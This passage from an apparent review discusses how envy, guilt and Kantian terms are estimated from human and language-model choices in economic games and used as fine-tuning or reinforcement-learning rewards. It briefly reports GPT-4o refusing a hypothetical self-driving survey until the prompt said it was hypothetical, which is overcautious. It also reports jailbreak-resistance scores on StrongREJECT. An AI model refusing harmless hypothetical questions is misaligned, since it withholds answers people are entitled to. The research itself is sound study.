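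The Kantian weight, κ, is positive in all of these estimates. In the draft, the median individual had κ = 0.18, and people with a higher κ tended to have a higher envy weight (correlation 0.42). A finite mixture model with two types fitted much better than a representative agent. Both types had a positive κ, but people of one type disliked inequality in either direction, while people of the other disliked being behind and enjoyed being ahead. In the published version, van Leeuwen and Alger describe two or three types, who combine a Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, being behind or both. Adding κ improved predictions of held-out choices about as much as better-known motives such as altruism and reciprocity did.

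### When a second mover returns cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation pays each player R and mutual defection pays each P. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T and leaves the cooperator with S. After the first mover has cooperated, a second mover with a guilt weight β but no Kantian concern makes the same comparison as in Blanco and colleagues' London game, here between R and T − β(T − S). Returning cooperation is at least as good when

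β ≥ (T − R) / (T − S)

The threshold is the payoff given up (T − R) divided by the gap avoided (T − S). When T, R, P and S are 80, 75, 30 and 20, it is 5/60, or 0.08. When they are 90, 45, 15 and 10, it is 45/80, or 0.56.

The Kantian term changes the condition. If the second mover would also have cooperated when moving first, and expects a share q of first movers to cooperate, the condition becomes

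βq(T − S) + κ(2R − T − S) ≥ (1 − κ)q(T − R)

Guilt and the lost payoff matter only when the opponent has cooperated, so both are multiplied by q. The Kantian term has no q because it concerns an imagined match against oneself. With payoffs of 80, 65, 25 and 20, the pooled guilt weight of 0.24 is just below the threshold of 0.25. Once κ = 0.10 is added and q is set to the subjects' average guess of about 0.33, the left side is 7.8 and the right side is 4.5, so the person cooperates.

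A higher κ doesn't always favor cooperation. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, two cooperators earn 90 points between them, while a cooperator and a defector earn 100. Someone who might end up in either role would earn more on average if everyone exploited cooperation, so the Kantian term is negative.

### Lemons and low offers

Because κ depends on imagining oneself in the other role, it should matter more when people have that role in mind. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024) tested this with a choice modeled on selling a lemon, a product with a defect the buyer doesn't know about. The selfish option gained the chooser G and cost the other person L, and the chooser was ahead either way. For half the decisions, the instructions pointed out that the chooser was equally likely to be in either role.

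Choosers take the selfish option when G ≥ β(G + L) if they don't think about that, and when G − κL ≥ β(G + L) if they do. For example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 25, the pooled weights make the right side 8.4. The left side is 10 without the reminder and 7.5 with it, so the reminder leads the chooser to reject the selfish option.

Subjects did choose the selfish option less often when reminded, and they chose it more often when the instructions described it as a sale than when the wording was neutral. The reminder's effect supports the Kantian account but doesn't prove it, since earlier researchers attributed similar effects to emotion or to the complexity of the instructions. The effect of market wording is harder to reconcile with fixed weights, and Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's estimates of both β and κ differ between the two wordings, sometimes by a lot. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based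 Preferences* makes the related objection that homo moralis preferences over money still depend only on outcomes, so they can't explain responses to the wording of a choice.

Van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects always chose without knowing their role. The κ estimated from their choices may therefore be too high for people or agents who know their role.

In ultimatum games, κ cannot produce rejections by itself. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe show that a responder rejects positive offers only if α is above zero, as long as κ is below 1. If each unit of money is equally valuable, a responder who would offer at least as much themselves accepts a share s of the pie when

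s ≥ α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With α = 0.16, the responder's lowest acceptable share is 12% at κ = 0 and 20% at κ = 0.5. With α = 0, it is zero at both values of κ. The Kantian weight κ amplifies the effect of envy by reducing the weight on the responder's actual payoff.

They also estimated three types from the Tilburg data. Two would reject some positive offers. Although these two have similar Kantian weights, one would give nothing as a dictator and the other would give a substantial share. The predicted rejections are less frequent than in other experiments, so Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the exercise as qualitative.

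### GPT-4o as an experimental subject

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of the 18 Tilburg games 50 times, with every game in a new conversation. The model stated its choices in both roles and its guesses about other players. Its responses were limited to 20 characters, so it could not reason in writing.

GPT-4o returned cooperation in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 31% for people, and returned trust in 95% of the trust games, compared with 33%. Payoffs made little difference. It still returned cooperation 90% of the time when doing so lowered its payoff by 45 points. It expected only 67% of others to return cooperation, lower than its own rate.

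Fitting van Leeuwen and Alger's formula to these choices gives α = 0.04, β = 0.61, κ = 0.05 and λ = 1.77. The guilt weight, β, is above the cooperation threshold in all six prisoner's dilemmas, where the highest threshold is 0.56. An agent that always returned cooperation regardless of the payoffs would behave the same way, so these games don't show whether the model strongly dislikes being ahead or follows a fixed rule. Lu and colleagues suspect a fixed rule, and describe the parameters as a summary of behavior, not as the model's true preferences.

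The summary also depends on the prompt. The estimates come from instructions that Lu and colleagues reworded for a language model. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 2% of the time under those instructions, and 95% of the time under the instructions given to human subjects. Without a Kantian term, cooperating after a defection in all six games requires an envy weight α below −0.25, because cooperating can mean giving up 20 points to end up 80 points behind the other player. The two patterns imply very different values of α, although Lu and colleagues call them qualitatively similar.

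Other attempts to estimate a language model's utility function have had the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues cite *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), in which Thomas Cook and colleagues estimated inequality aversion from a model's choices in allocation games. The choices had an interpretable structure, but the estimated preferences changed with the framing and were less stable in more complex tasks.

Prompting GPT-4o to act on different preferences did not work well either. When Lu and colleagues told it to earn as many points as possible for itself, it still returned cooperation almost every time.

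### Four hundred worked examples

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents by training it to imitate answers rather than maximize rewards. Both agents' formulas set α and β to zero, with κ at zero for the selfish agent and 0.5 for the moral agent. They chose this Kantian weight themselves, at five times the pooled human estimate, and used the human data only to set the agents' beliefs about other players.

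Each agent had 400 training examples, which were sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. A program calculated the best strategy for each game on the assumption that 33% of others cooperate first, 28% return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection. In one example for the selfish agent, the payoffs are 90, 81, 38 and 34. Cooperating first earns an expected 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points, and defecting earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. The target answer is therefore to cooperate as first mover but defect as second mover, with the calculation written out.

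The published template for the moral agent contains an error that anyone reusing it should correct. In the rule for responding to a defection, the template multiplies the Kantian term by the probability that the agent cooperates first, but it should use the probability that the agent defects first. With the payoffs above, the printed rule would make an agent that cooperates first also cooperate after a defection. The trained agent rarely did that, so it seems to have learned more from the final answers than from this line.

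Lu and colleagues chose 320 of each agent's examples because the agent's best strategy in them differed from what other kinds of agent, such as altruists, would do. This seems to have backfired for the selfish agent. A selfish second mover always defects, so its second moves were the same in every example, and the selection favored examples in which it should cooperate when moving first. After training, it cooperated when moving first in all six test games, although by its own stated beliefs it would have earned more by defecting in each. Lu and colleagues suspect that the selection of examples caused this. An agent that had only memorized "cooperate when moving first, defect when moving second" would have produced the same results.

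They fitted the utility function again to see which weights the training had produced:

| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent: intended | Selfish agent: fitted | Moral agent: intended | Moral agent: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Choice noise (λ) | 7.19 | 1.77 | – | 4.53 | – | 2.41 |

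The moral agent's κ came close to its target, but its guilt weight fell only from 0.61 to 0.44. The selfish agent's guilt weight fell further, to about the human level, but its κ tripled when it should have fallen to zero.

Lu and colleagues point out that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, because the actual and imagined opponents are then nearly the same. This applies to the moral agent, which returned cooperation 89% of the time and expected 80% of others to do so.

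Its choices as second mover raise more doubt about what it learned:

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Guilt weight needed | People | GPT-4o | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% | 100% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% | 32% |

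A guilt weight of 0.44, with no Kantian concern, predicts cooperation in the first five games and defection in the last, which is roughly what the agent did. The formula it was supposed to learn predicts defection in the fifth game, but the agent cooperated every time. In that game, the Kantian term is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. The agent expected 90% of first movers to cooperate, so by returning cooperation it gave up 0.5 × 0.9 × 35, or about 16 points.

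Lu and colleagues cite the drop to 32% in the last game as a sign that the agent responds to moral logic. Their discussion of the drop gives the payoffs of the fifth game, but their results table shows the drop in the sixth. Defection is the Kantian choice in the sixth game, where exploitation raises the total payoff. Someone with a moderate guilt weight would also defect, so the drop doesn't show whether the agent was following the Kantian rule or guilt.

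### Trust and ultimatum games

Neither agent had trained on these games, so the games test whether the preferences transferred. No agent with fixed weights could produce some of the trust results. In two versions, returning trust pays both players 50. Keeping the money pays the agent 80 and the investor 20 in one version, and 90 and 10 in the other. The guilt threshold is one half in both, and the Kantian term is zero. An agent with fixed weights must therefore favor the same action in both, but the moral agent returned trust 30% of the time in the first and 100% in the second. Even a logit model with choice noise can't put one rate below half and the other above it.

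The selfish agent should have kept the money every time, but returned it 55% of the time. In each of the three pairs of games, it returned the money more often when doing so meant giving up 10 more points. A version trained without cues about the agent's identity returned the money 9% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that these cues have a limited effect on behavior, but here they made a large difference.

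The failure in the ultimatum games is plainer still. Rejecting an unequal offer left both players with 10 points.

| Proposer's and responder's payoffs | Gain from accepting | People who accepted | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 30 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 65, 35 | 25 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 70, 30 | 20 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 75, 25 | 15 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
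| 80, 20 | 10 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 85, 15 | 5 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Accepting always paid more, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would have accepted every offer. The selfish agent never accepted 15 points, and it usually turned down 25 to get 10. Turning down 25 for 10 requires an envy weight (α) above 0.3, but the estimate fitted to all its choices was −0.03. The agent always cooperated as first mover, which lowers the estimate, while its rejections raise it, so neither pattern is visible in the pooled value.

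Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's result implies that the moral agent should have accepted every offer too, because its formula had no envy term and κ was below 1. Lu and colleagues also say that a Kantian player accepts any offer, yet their moral agent rejected half of them. They describe the selfish agent's acceptance rate as consistent with its beliefs about the other player, but a responder already knows the offer when it decides, so its payoff doesn't depend on those beliefs.

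Before training, GPT-4o accepted 92% of the offers. Training on examples from one game therefore made both agents worse at following their own formulas in another. If the 20-character limit also applied to the trained agents, they had no room to write out the calculations they had learned, which may explain some of the errors.

### Cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on tasks further from the training data. One was a survey about self-driving cars, published in 2016 by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. Respondents imagine a car that can either kill its passengers or stay on course and kill 10 or 20 pedestrians. GPT-4o often refused to answer until the prompt explained that the scenario was hypothetical.

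GPT-4o and both trained agents judged it moral to sacrifice the passenger every time, compared with about three quarters of people. They differed more when asked, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives:

| Passenger besides the buyer | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |

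The selfish agent's answers do not fit Lu and colleagues' interpretation of them as self-interest that responds to personal stakes. The buyer dies in either case, so someone who cared only about their own payoff would reject the car whoever else was in it. They would want the car that protects its passengers, but the selfish agent rated its likelihood of buying that one at 0 and 1. The selfish agent was also erratic. The answers that averaged 20 had a standard deviation of 40.1, the largest possible with that average, so it must have answered 0 in about 160 sessions and 100 in the other 40. Lu and colleagues interpret the moral agent's answers as a consistent Kantian rule, but they are close to those of untrained GPT-4o.

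In the pricing task, two copies of an agent sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price was $1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was $1.93. One prompt stressed protecting profit, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that an agent sells more units when it undercuts its rival.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
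|---|---|---|---|
| Protect profit | $1.84 | $1.73 | $1.64 |
| Explore and undercut | $1.53 | $1.48 | $1.44 |

The moral agents set the lowest prices under both prompts, which is good for customers. Their prices were below the competitive level, which Lu and colleagues call consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula implies prices above that level. A Kantian seller considers how much profit it would make if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With the demand equation from the experiment, two sellers with κ = 0.5 would settle at about $1.71 each. The formula doesn't include customers, so a seller that followed it would be more inclined to collude.

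Something other than the Kantian term must therefore have lowered the prices. Each condition had only three runs, and the averages come from the last 20 rounds of each, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The safety results are the most surprising. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get around safety training, from 0.22 to 0.84. The fine-tuned model also complied with 96% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 92%, so it had not simply started refusing everything. Its accuracy on short factual questions hardly changed. On a test of social bias, it correctly answered "unknown" to 97% of the questions that lacked the necessary information.

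It is hard to see why 400 prisoner's dilemmas would have these effects. Lu and colleagues report results for one fine-tuned model without saying whether it was the selfish or the moral one, and they did not fine-tune a comparison model on unrelated examples. The gains could come from the economic content, from practice at step-by-step reasoning, or from fine-tuning of any kind.

Lu and colleagues present the project as a proof of concept, with few examples, simplified settings and highly stylized agents. They caution that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to be helpful and inoffensive, so their fine-tuning probably changed its behavior only within a narrow range. They recommend the method where a designer can write down a measurable utility function and the agent's task resembles the training task. The ultimatum results suggest that the two tasks must be very similar, since those games used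 the same kind of payoffs and nearly the same instructions as the training task.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since superseded it. Lu and colleagues also gave the 18 games to o3-mini and o4-mini, small reasoning models from early 2025, without fine-tuning them. Both almost never cooperated, invested or returned trust, and they accepted every unequal offer. Their choices fit the selfish formula much better than those of the agent trained on it. To turn these models into Kantian agents, a designer would have to make them more cooperative, whereas GPT-4o needed to become more selective.

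Later models have not all been selfish. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with reasoning turned off. In one game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take 75% of a growing pot. When the last turn offered an equal split, GPT-5.1 passed every time. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, ended the game from the third turn on.

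Saponara and colleagues also used a standard set of allocation choices to measure how much weight the models put on another person's payoff. The results changed with the prompt and the order of the options, much as GPT-4o's responses to defection changed with the instructions. But when the prompt assigned a model a weight taken from a human participant, the model generally passed more often at higher weights. Prompting with the whole range of human weights brought the models' play closer to people's, reducing the average error by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in the other.

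## Inequity and norm terms as rewards in reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues trained their agents on worked answers, but other researchers have used social utility functions directly as rewards. An influential early attempt used the Fehr–Schmidt formula to reward agents far simpler than a language model.

### Envy and guilt over time

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind placed groups of five agents in two simple video games. The agents were small neural networks that moved around a grid and earned 1 point for each apple they ate. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more of them are left nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents have eaten all its apples. In both games, an agent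 can give up 1 point to deduct 50 from another agent. Agents rewarded only for their own points failed to cooperate in either game.

The original formula compares final payoffs, but here one agent may eat an apple now and another ten steps later. Comparing the rewards of a single step would treat whoever had just eaten as far ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades with time:

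eᵢ(now) = d × eᵢ(one step earlier) + rᵢ(now)

where d is between 0 and 1 and rᵢ is the agent's own points in that step. The reward in each step is then

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

They tried many values of the two weights and got their strongest results with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. The envy weight is about eleven times the human average for envy in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, and the guilt weight is less than a sixth of the average for guilt.

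These numbers are not comparable with the human ones, though, because the agent is penalized for the same lead in every step until it fades. If d is 0.95, an agent that eats one apple more than the others is ahead by 1 in that step, by 0.95 in the next and so on, which adds up to 20. A guilt weight of 0.05 therefore subtracts a total of 1 point of reward for that apple, as an ordinary guilt weight of about 1 would. With a weight of 0.331 in the same formula, the agent would lose more than six points of reward for every point of lead.

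The supplementary equations lead to the same conclusion. They imply that, in a large group, guilt cancels the short-term gain from defecting only if β times the share of cooperators is greater than 1. A β of 0.05 is too small to do that in a single comparison, so guilt has to accumulate across comparisons.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the group ate many more apples. An agent there reduces its guilt fastest by cleaning, because cleaning creates apples for the others. In Harvest, where cooperating means leaving apples alone, guilt helped only a little.

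Envy had the opposite pattern. It didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five stopped the others from overharvesting by fining them. If an agent is one apple behind one player and well ahead of the other three, fining that player removes the gap and cuts the agent's envy penalty by 5/4 = 1.25 points in that step alone, which is more than the agent loses by issuing the fine. However, the group lost huge amounts to fines.

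Hughes and colleagues think the envy and guilt terms helped mainly by giving the agents early feedback. Overharvesting does its damage long after the agent has eaten, and reinforcement learning is bad at connecting an action with a distant consequence. The two terms affect the agent's reward immediately. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the terms, which supports this explanation. The formula was therefore useful here partly as a training aid, and that use doesn't depend on whether it describes anyone's preferences.

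Other agents could easily exploit the guilty agents, and cooperation required nearly every agent in the group to be guilty. These limitations matter outside the laboratory.

Hughes and colleagues chose not to reward every agent with the group's total because an agent that shares in what others earn can learn to do nothing. This problem grows with the number of agents. Agents trained on a group total may also fit their behavior to the partners they trained with.

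Researchers have since turned other social utility functions into rewards in the same way. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) used the CES function, which fits Andreoni and Miller's data on giving better than a linear formula does. They applied it to each agent's expected future rewards instead of past ones, and report higher total rewards and more equal shares than inequity aversion achieved in Cleanup and Harvest. In the CES function, an agent with an exponent of 1 ignores inequality, and an exponent near 0 already puts considerable weight on equality, although they describe an agent with an exponent of 0 as ignoring inequality.

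### When the players' roles are unequal

Fehr and Schmidt took equal payoffs as the fair outcome because laboratory subjects enter the experiment as equals. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines equality-based rewards when the agents are not equals. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, the second prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Payoffs are years in prison, with a minus sign.

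| | First prisoner | Second prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −6 |
| Only the second defects | −3 | −5 |
| Only the first defects | 0 | −8 |
| Both defect | −2 | −7 |

The second prisoner is worse off than the first in every row, even after betraying the first. Guilt therefore never applies to this player, so no value of β can discourage the betrayal, and envy makes it more attractive. Against a cooperator, the second prisoner's utility is −6 − 5α from cooperating and −5 − 2α from defecting, so defecting gains 1 + 3α. With the average human envy weight of 0.467, this gain is equivalent to 2.4 years, compared with 1 year without envy.

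Demir and colleagues got similar results when they trained agents in video games. In their version of Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five 1.5. Agents could also zap one another out of the game for 25 steps. With the inequity-aversion reward, the low earners stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. With a second reward, based on the ratio of an agent's total to the average of the others' totals, the low earners zapped the high earners in particular, since that narrowed the gap.

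Their main correction measures each agent against its own range of outcomes:

adjusted total = (running total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

In the prisoners' example, mutual cooperation now gives both players 0.67, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. Guilt now applies to the second prisoner, as it should. Demir and colleagues also let the designer give stronger weights to agents with more influence over the game, and had agents estimate others' totals from the agents they could see. With all three changes, both kinds of agent cooperated more in Harvest, and the targeted zapping stopped. In a two-player game about collecting colored coins, the agents learned to take only their own coins.

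The correction changes what the weights mean, because the gaps now lie between 0 and 1 while the agent's own reward is still in its original units. In a single round of the prisoners' game, a guilt weight would have to be at least 1 to stop the second prisoner from defecting against a cooperator. If the agent's own reward were also rescaled, a weight of one third would be enough. A weight estimated on people would need to be converted before it could be used in either version.

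Whether the correction is fair depends on why the agents' ranges differ. An agent that repeats its best result so far scores 1, even if that result is poor, so the reward counts it as no worse off than a rich agent at the top of a much higher range. That is sensible if the difference in range is legitimate, as a longer sentence for a repeat offender might be. But if one agent is poor because others have always exploited it, the correction hides the inequality that the formula was supposed to detect.

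All these rewards also need information about how others are doing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) replaced others' reward signals with estimates. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees other agents do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates and also looked ahead to future rewards collected more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards collected the most. The estimates are accurate only if all agents value the same things, which is doubtful when an agent negotiates with strangers.

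Mohamed and colleagues also noticed that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, because someone has to clean the river. The Fehr–Schmidt formula does little for that agent in a large group because it averages the gaps. If four agents have 10 apples each and the fifth has none, each of the four loses only 2.5β, which is less than one apple at the average β estimated for humans.

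### A guilt weight from happiness ratings

Hughes and colleagues searched for weights that produced cooperation. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead tried to measure a weight in people. They used public data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. The participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few rounds. They did the task in a brain scanner, but Mehta and Shah used only the choices and ratings.

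The guilt weight is the extra unhappiness a participant feels after a partner's bad outcome when the participant rather than the partner made the choice. A regression estimated it at 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, which gives a 95% interval from about −13 to 16 and a one-sided p-value of 0.44. These data are compatible with strong guilt, no guilt or enjoyment of a partner's losses.

They then trained two agents to play a similar lottery game, in which the agent making the choice receives

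own payoff − w × partner's shortfall after a risky choice

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average. If the lottery pays 15 points more or less than its average, the expected penalty for choosing it is half of 15w, or about 8.4 points at w = 1.118. The agents were trained with four different weights:

| Weight (w) | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
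| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 (estimated) | 45.9% |
| People | 48.4% |

Mehta and Shah conclude that the agents behaved more like people with the human estimate than with weights picked by a designer. They acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

The match is weak support for the method because the table contains only one human rate, and the agents' rate rises with w, so some weight was bound to reproduce it. If the agents' rate keeps rising as it does between weights of 1 and 1.118, it equals the human rate near 1.17 and is within 2.5 percentage points of it only from about 1.12 to 1.21. Even if the true weight were in the middle of that range, an estimate with a standard error of 7.39 would fall inside it only about once in 200 attempts, so the close match was mostly luck. The agents were also trained only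 once at each weight, always with the same random seed, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between runs.

The units don't match either. The regression measures points of happiness per bad outcome, while w in the reward is points of payoff per point of shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.11, and the agents would probably have chosen the safe option about as rarely as the selfish ones did.

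People may have chosen safely out of risk aversion rather than guilt, since many people avoid risk even when only their own money is at stake. The agents were rewarded for average payoffs and had no such aversion, so the penalty had to produce nearly all of their additional caution. A better test would compare people and agents on how much more often they choose safely when a partner is affected than when they play alone.

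### Four rewards for a small language model

Language models usually start out cooperative, as GPT-4o was in the Tilburg games, but reinforcement learning can remove this tendency. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained several open models on their own payoffs in repeated games, and all of them drifted toward greedy play. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, because it cooperated too much.

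Piche and colleagues fixed this without a moral term by changing how the agents learn. Their method strengthens actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well, and weakens them when the agent has done badly. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperators and punished greedy players. The method requires the other player's rewards during training, but not afterwards.

Tennant and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, changed the reward instead. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees what the other did in the previous round, and then both choose at the same time. The payoffs in each round are:

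| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent's payoff comes first. They compared four rewards:

- Selfish: own payoff
- Deontological: −ξ if the agent defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
- Utilitarian: own payoff + other's payoff
- Combined: own payoff, minus ξ if the agent defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round

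The deontological reward has one rule, not to betray a cooperator, and the penalty ξ for breaking it was 3. The reward is named after theories that judge acts by rules instead of consequences. Like Krupka and Weber's norm term, it scores the action itself, but the designers wrote the rule without asking anyone to rate it.

With these payoffs, defecting always earns the agent exactly 1 more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does in the current round, and it always costs the other player 3. That makes it easy to work out how much more each reward gives for cooperating than for defecting:

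| Reward | Other cooperated last round | Other defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 |
| Combined | +2 | −1 |

An agent that maximizes the reward of each round would always defect under the selfish reward and always cooperate under the utilitarian one. Under the combined reward, it would copy the other player's last move. The deontological reward doesn't depend on how the agent treats a defector, so the agent may treat defectors as the original model did.

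The main training opponent was tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates at first and then repeats the agent's previous move. Gemma learned a selfish strategy when trained on its own payoff, and further training with a moral reward could make it unlearn that strategy. This result is the closest to practical use because a company might well want to correct an agent that had already learned to maximize its own returns.

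The more an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat, however, the less often it meets a defection, so it gets little practice in the situation where the four rewards differ most in the conditional behavior they encourage. Cooperating with tit-for-tat can also be purely selfish. Defecting once gains 1 point now, but restoring cooperation loses 3 points in the next round. A selfish agent that values the next round at least a third as much as the current one should therefore cooperate. How the agent treats opponents that don't retaliate is better evidence of a moral disposition.

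### How large the penalty has to be

In a single round against a player who is sure to cooperate and who also cooperated in the previous round, the combined reward is 3 for cooperating and 4 − ξ for defecting. The agent is therefore indifferent when the penalty ξ is 1 and does better by cooperating when it is larger.

A guilt weight does the same job when it reaches (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 0.25, by the rule derived for van Leeuwen and Alger's games. The defector ends up 4 points ahead, and 0.25 × 4 is again 1. In this matrix, each guilt weight therefore corresponds to a penalty four times as large:

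| Guilt weight (β) | Equivalent penalty (ξ) | Reward for defecting against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.331 (human average) | 1.32 | 2.68 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 |

The penalty that Tennant and colleagues chose is three times the minimum and equivalent to more than twice the average human guilt weight. Some margin above the minimum is useful in training, because the usual penalty for drifting from the original model limits how much a small reward for cooperating can change the model's behavior. If that drift penalty has a strength of 1, the best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies the original odds of cooperating by e², or about 7.4, when ξ is 3, but by only about 1.6 when ξ is 1.5.

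Under the purely deontological reward, by contrast, the agent gains nothing from defecting, so any positive penalty ξ makes cooperation the best response to a cooperator. The size of ξ affects only how quickly and firmly the agent learns this response.

The equivalence holds only in this matrix, because the penalty is a fixed number of points while guilt grows with the payoff gap. If every payoff were multiplied by 10, a betrayal would gain 10 points. The threshold for the guilt weight would still be 0.25, but a penalty of 3 would no longer deter betrayal. That penalty would also fail in all six of the Tilburg prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting against a cooperator gains between 5 and 45 points. Krupka and Weber's weight on norms had the same problem.

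Uncertainty about the other player separates the two terms further. The penalty depends on what the other player did last round, which the agent knows. Guilt and envy depend on what the other player is about to do. If the agent believes that the other player will cooperate with probability q, the Fehr–Schmidt formula favors cooperation when

q × (4β − 1) ≥ (1 − q) × (1 + 4α)

With the average human weights, an agent cooperates only if q, the probability that its partner will cooperate, is at least 0.90. It would therefore defect against a partner who had cooperated in every previous round if it thought there was a 15% chance that the partner would defect in the next. An agent under the combined reward would still cooperate, because the penalty outweighs the 1-point gain from defecting, whatever the partner does. This helps sustain cooperation with a reliable partner, but a partner who defects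 can exploit it.

### The same agents in other games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents on four other two-player games. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky because the other player may defect. In Chicken, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator, and mutual defection is the worst outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Defective Coordination reverses the usual labels, so the players do best when both defect.

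Some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games. The utilitarian agent, however, kept cooperating. In Defective Coordination, this lowered the total payoff it was trained to maximize.

In the training game, the two players' payoffs against a cooperator added up to 6 if the agent cooperated and 4 if it defected. Against a defector, the sums were 4 and 2. Cooperating therefore earned the higher reward in every round, and an agent that learned to always cooperate scored exactly as well as one that learned to add up the payoffs. Training did not favor adding up the payoffs, even though always cooperating fails when the payoffs change.

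By contrast, the deontological agent is right by its own standard to cooperate in Defective Coordination, because its rule forbids defecting after the other player has cooperated, whatever the payoffs. Both players would be better off defecting in this game, so the fault lies in the reward. In Bach or Stravinsky, the rule has no moral content, because neither option is more cooperative than the other and the choice of which to label cooperation is arbitrary.

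The agents may have learned something even narrower than "always cooperate." In further tests, they failed in some cases when Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the two actions or changed the order of the payoff matrix. Neither change affects which action helps the other player, so an agent that had learned to compare payoffs should have handled both, provided the model could read the matrix reliably. That may be difficult for a model with two billion parameters.

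*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the agents' moral strategies generalize. It also criticizes the approach for training only the final choice, which leaves the model's reasons unknown. The first objection is fair, but the similarity of the games also makes the failure in Defective Coordination informative. An agent that misapplies its rule when only the numbers in a two-by-two table change is unlikely to do better in a less familiar setting.

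A training set could prevent this failure if half of its games were like Defective Coordination. An agent that always cooperated would then lose reward in half of its training, and it would have to use the payoffs to do better. Varying the labels and the order of the matrix would rule out the other shortcuts. Varying the payoffs within a single kind of game is not enough, as Lu and colleagues' selfish agent showed.

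### From number games to text environments

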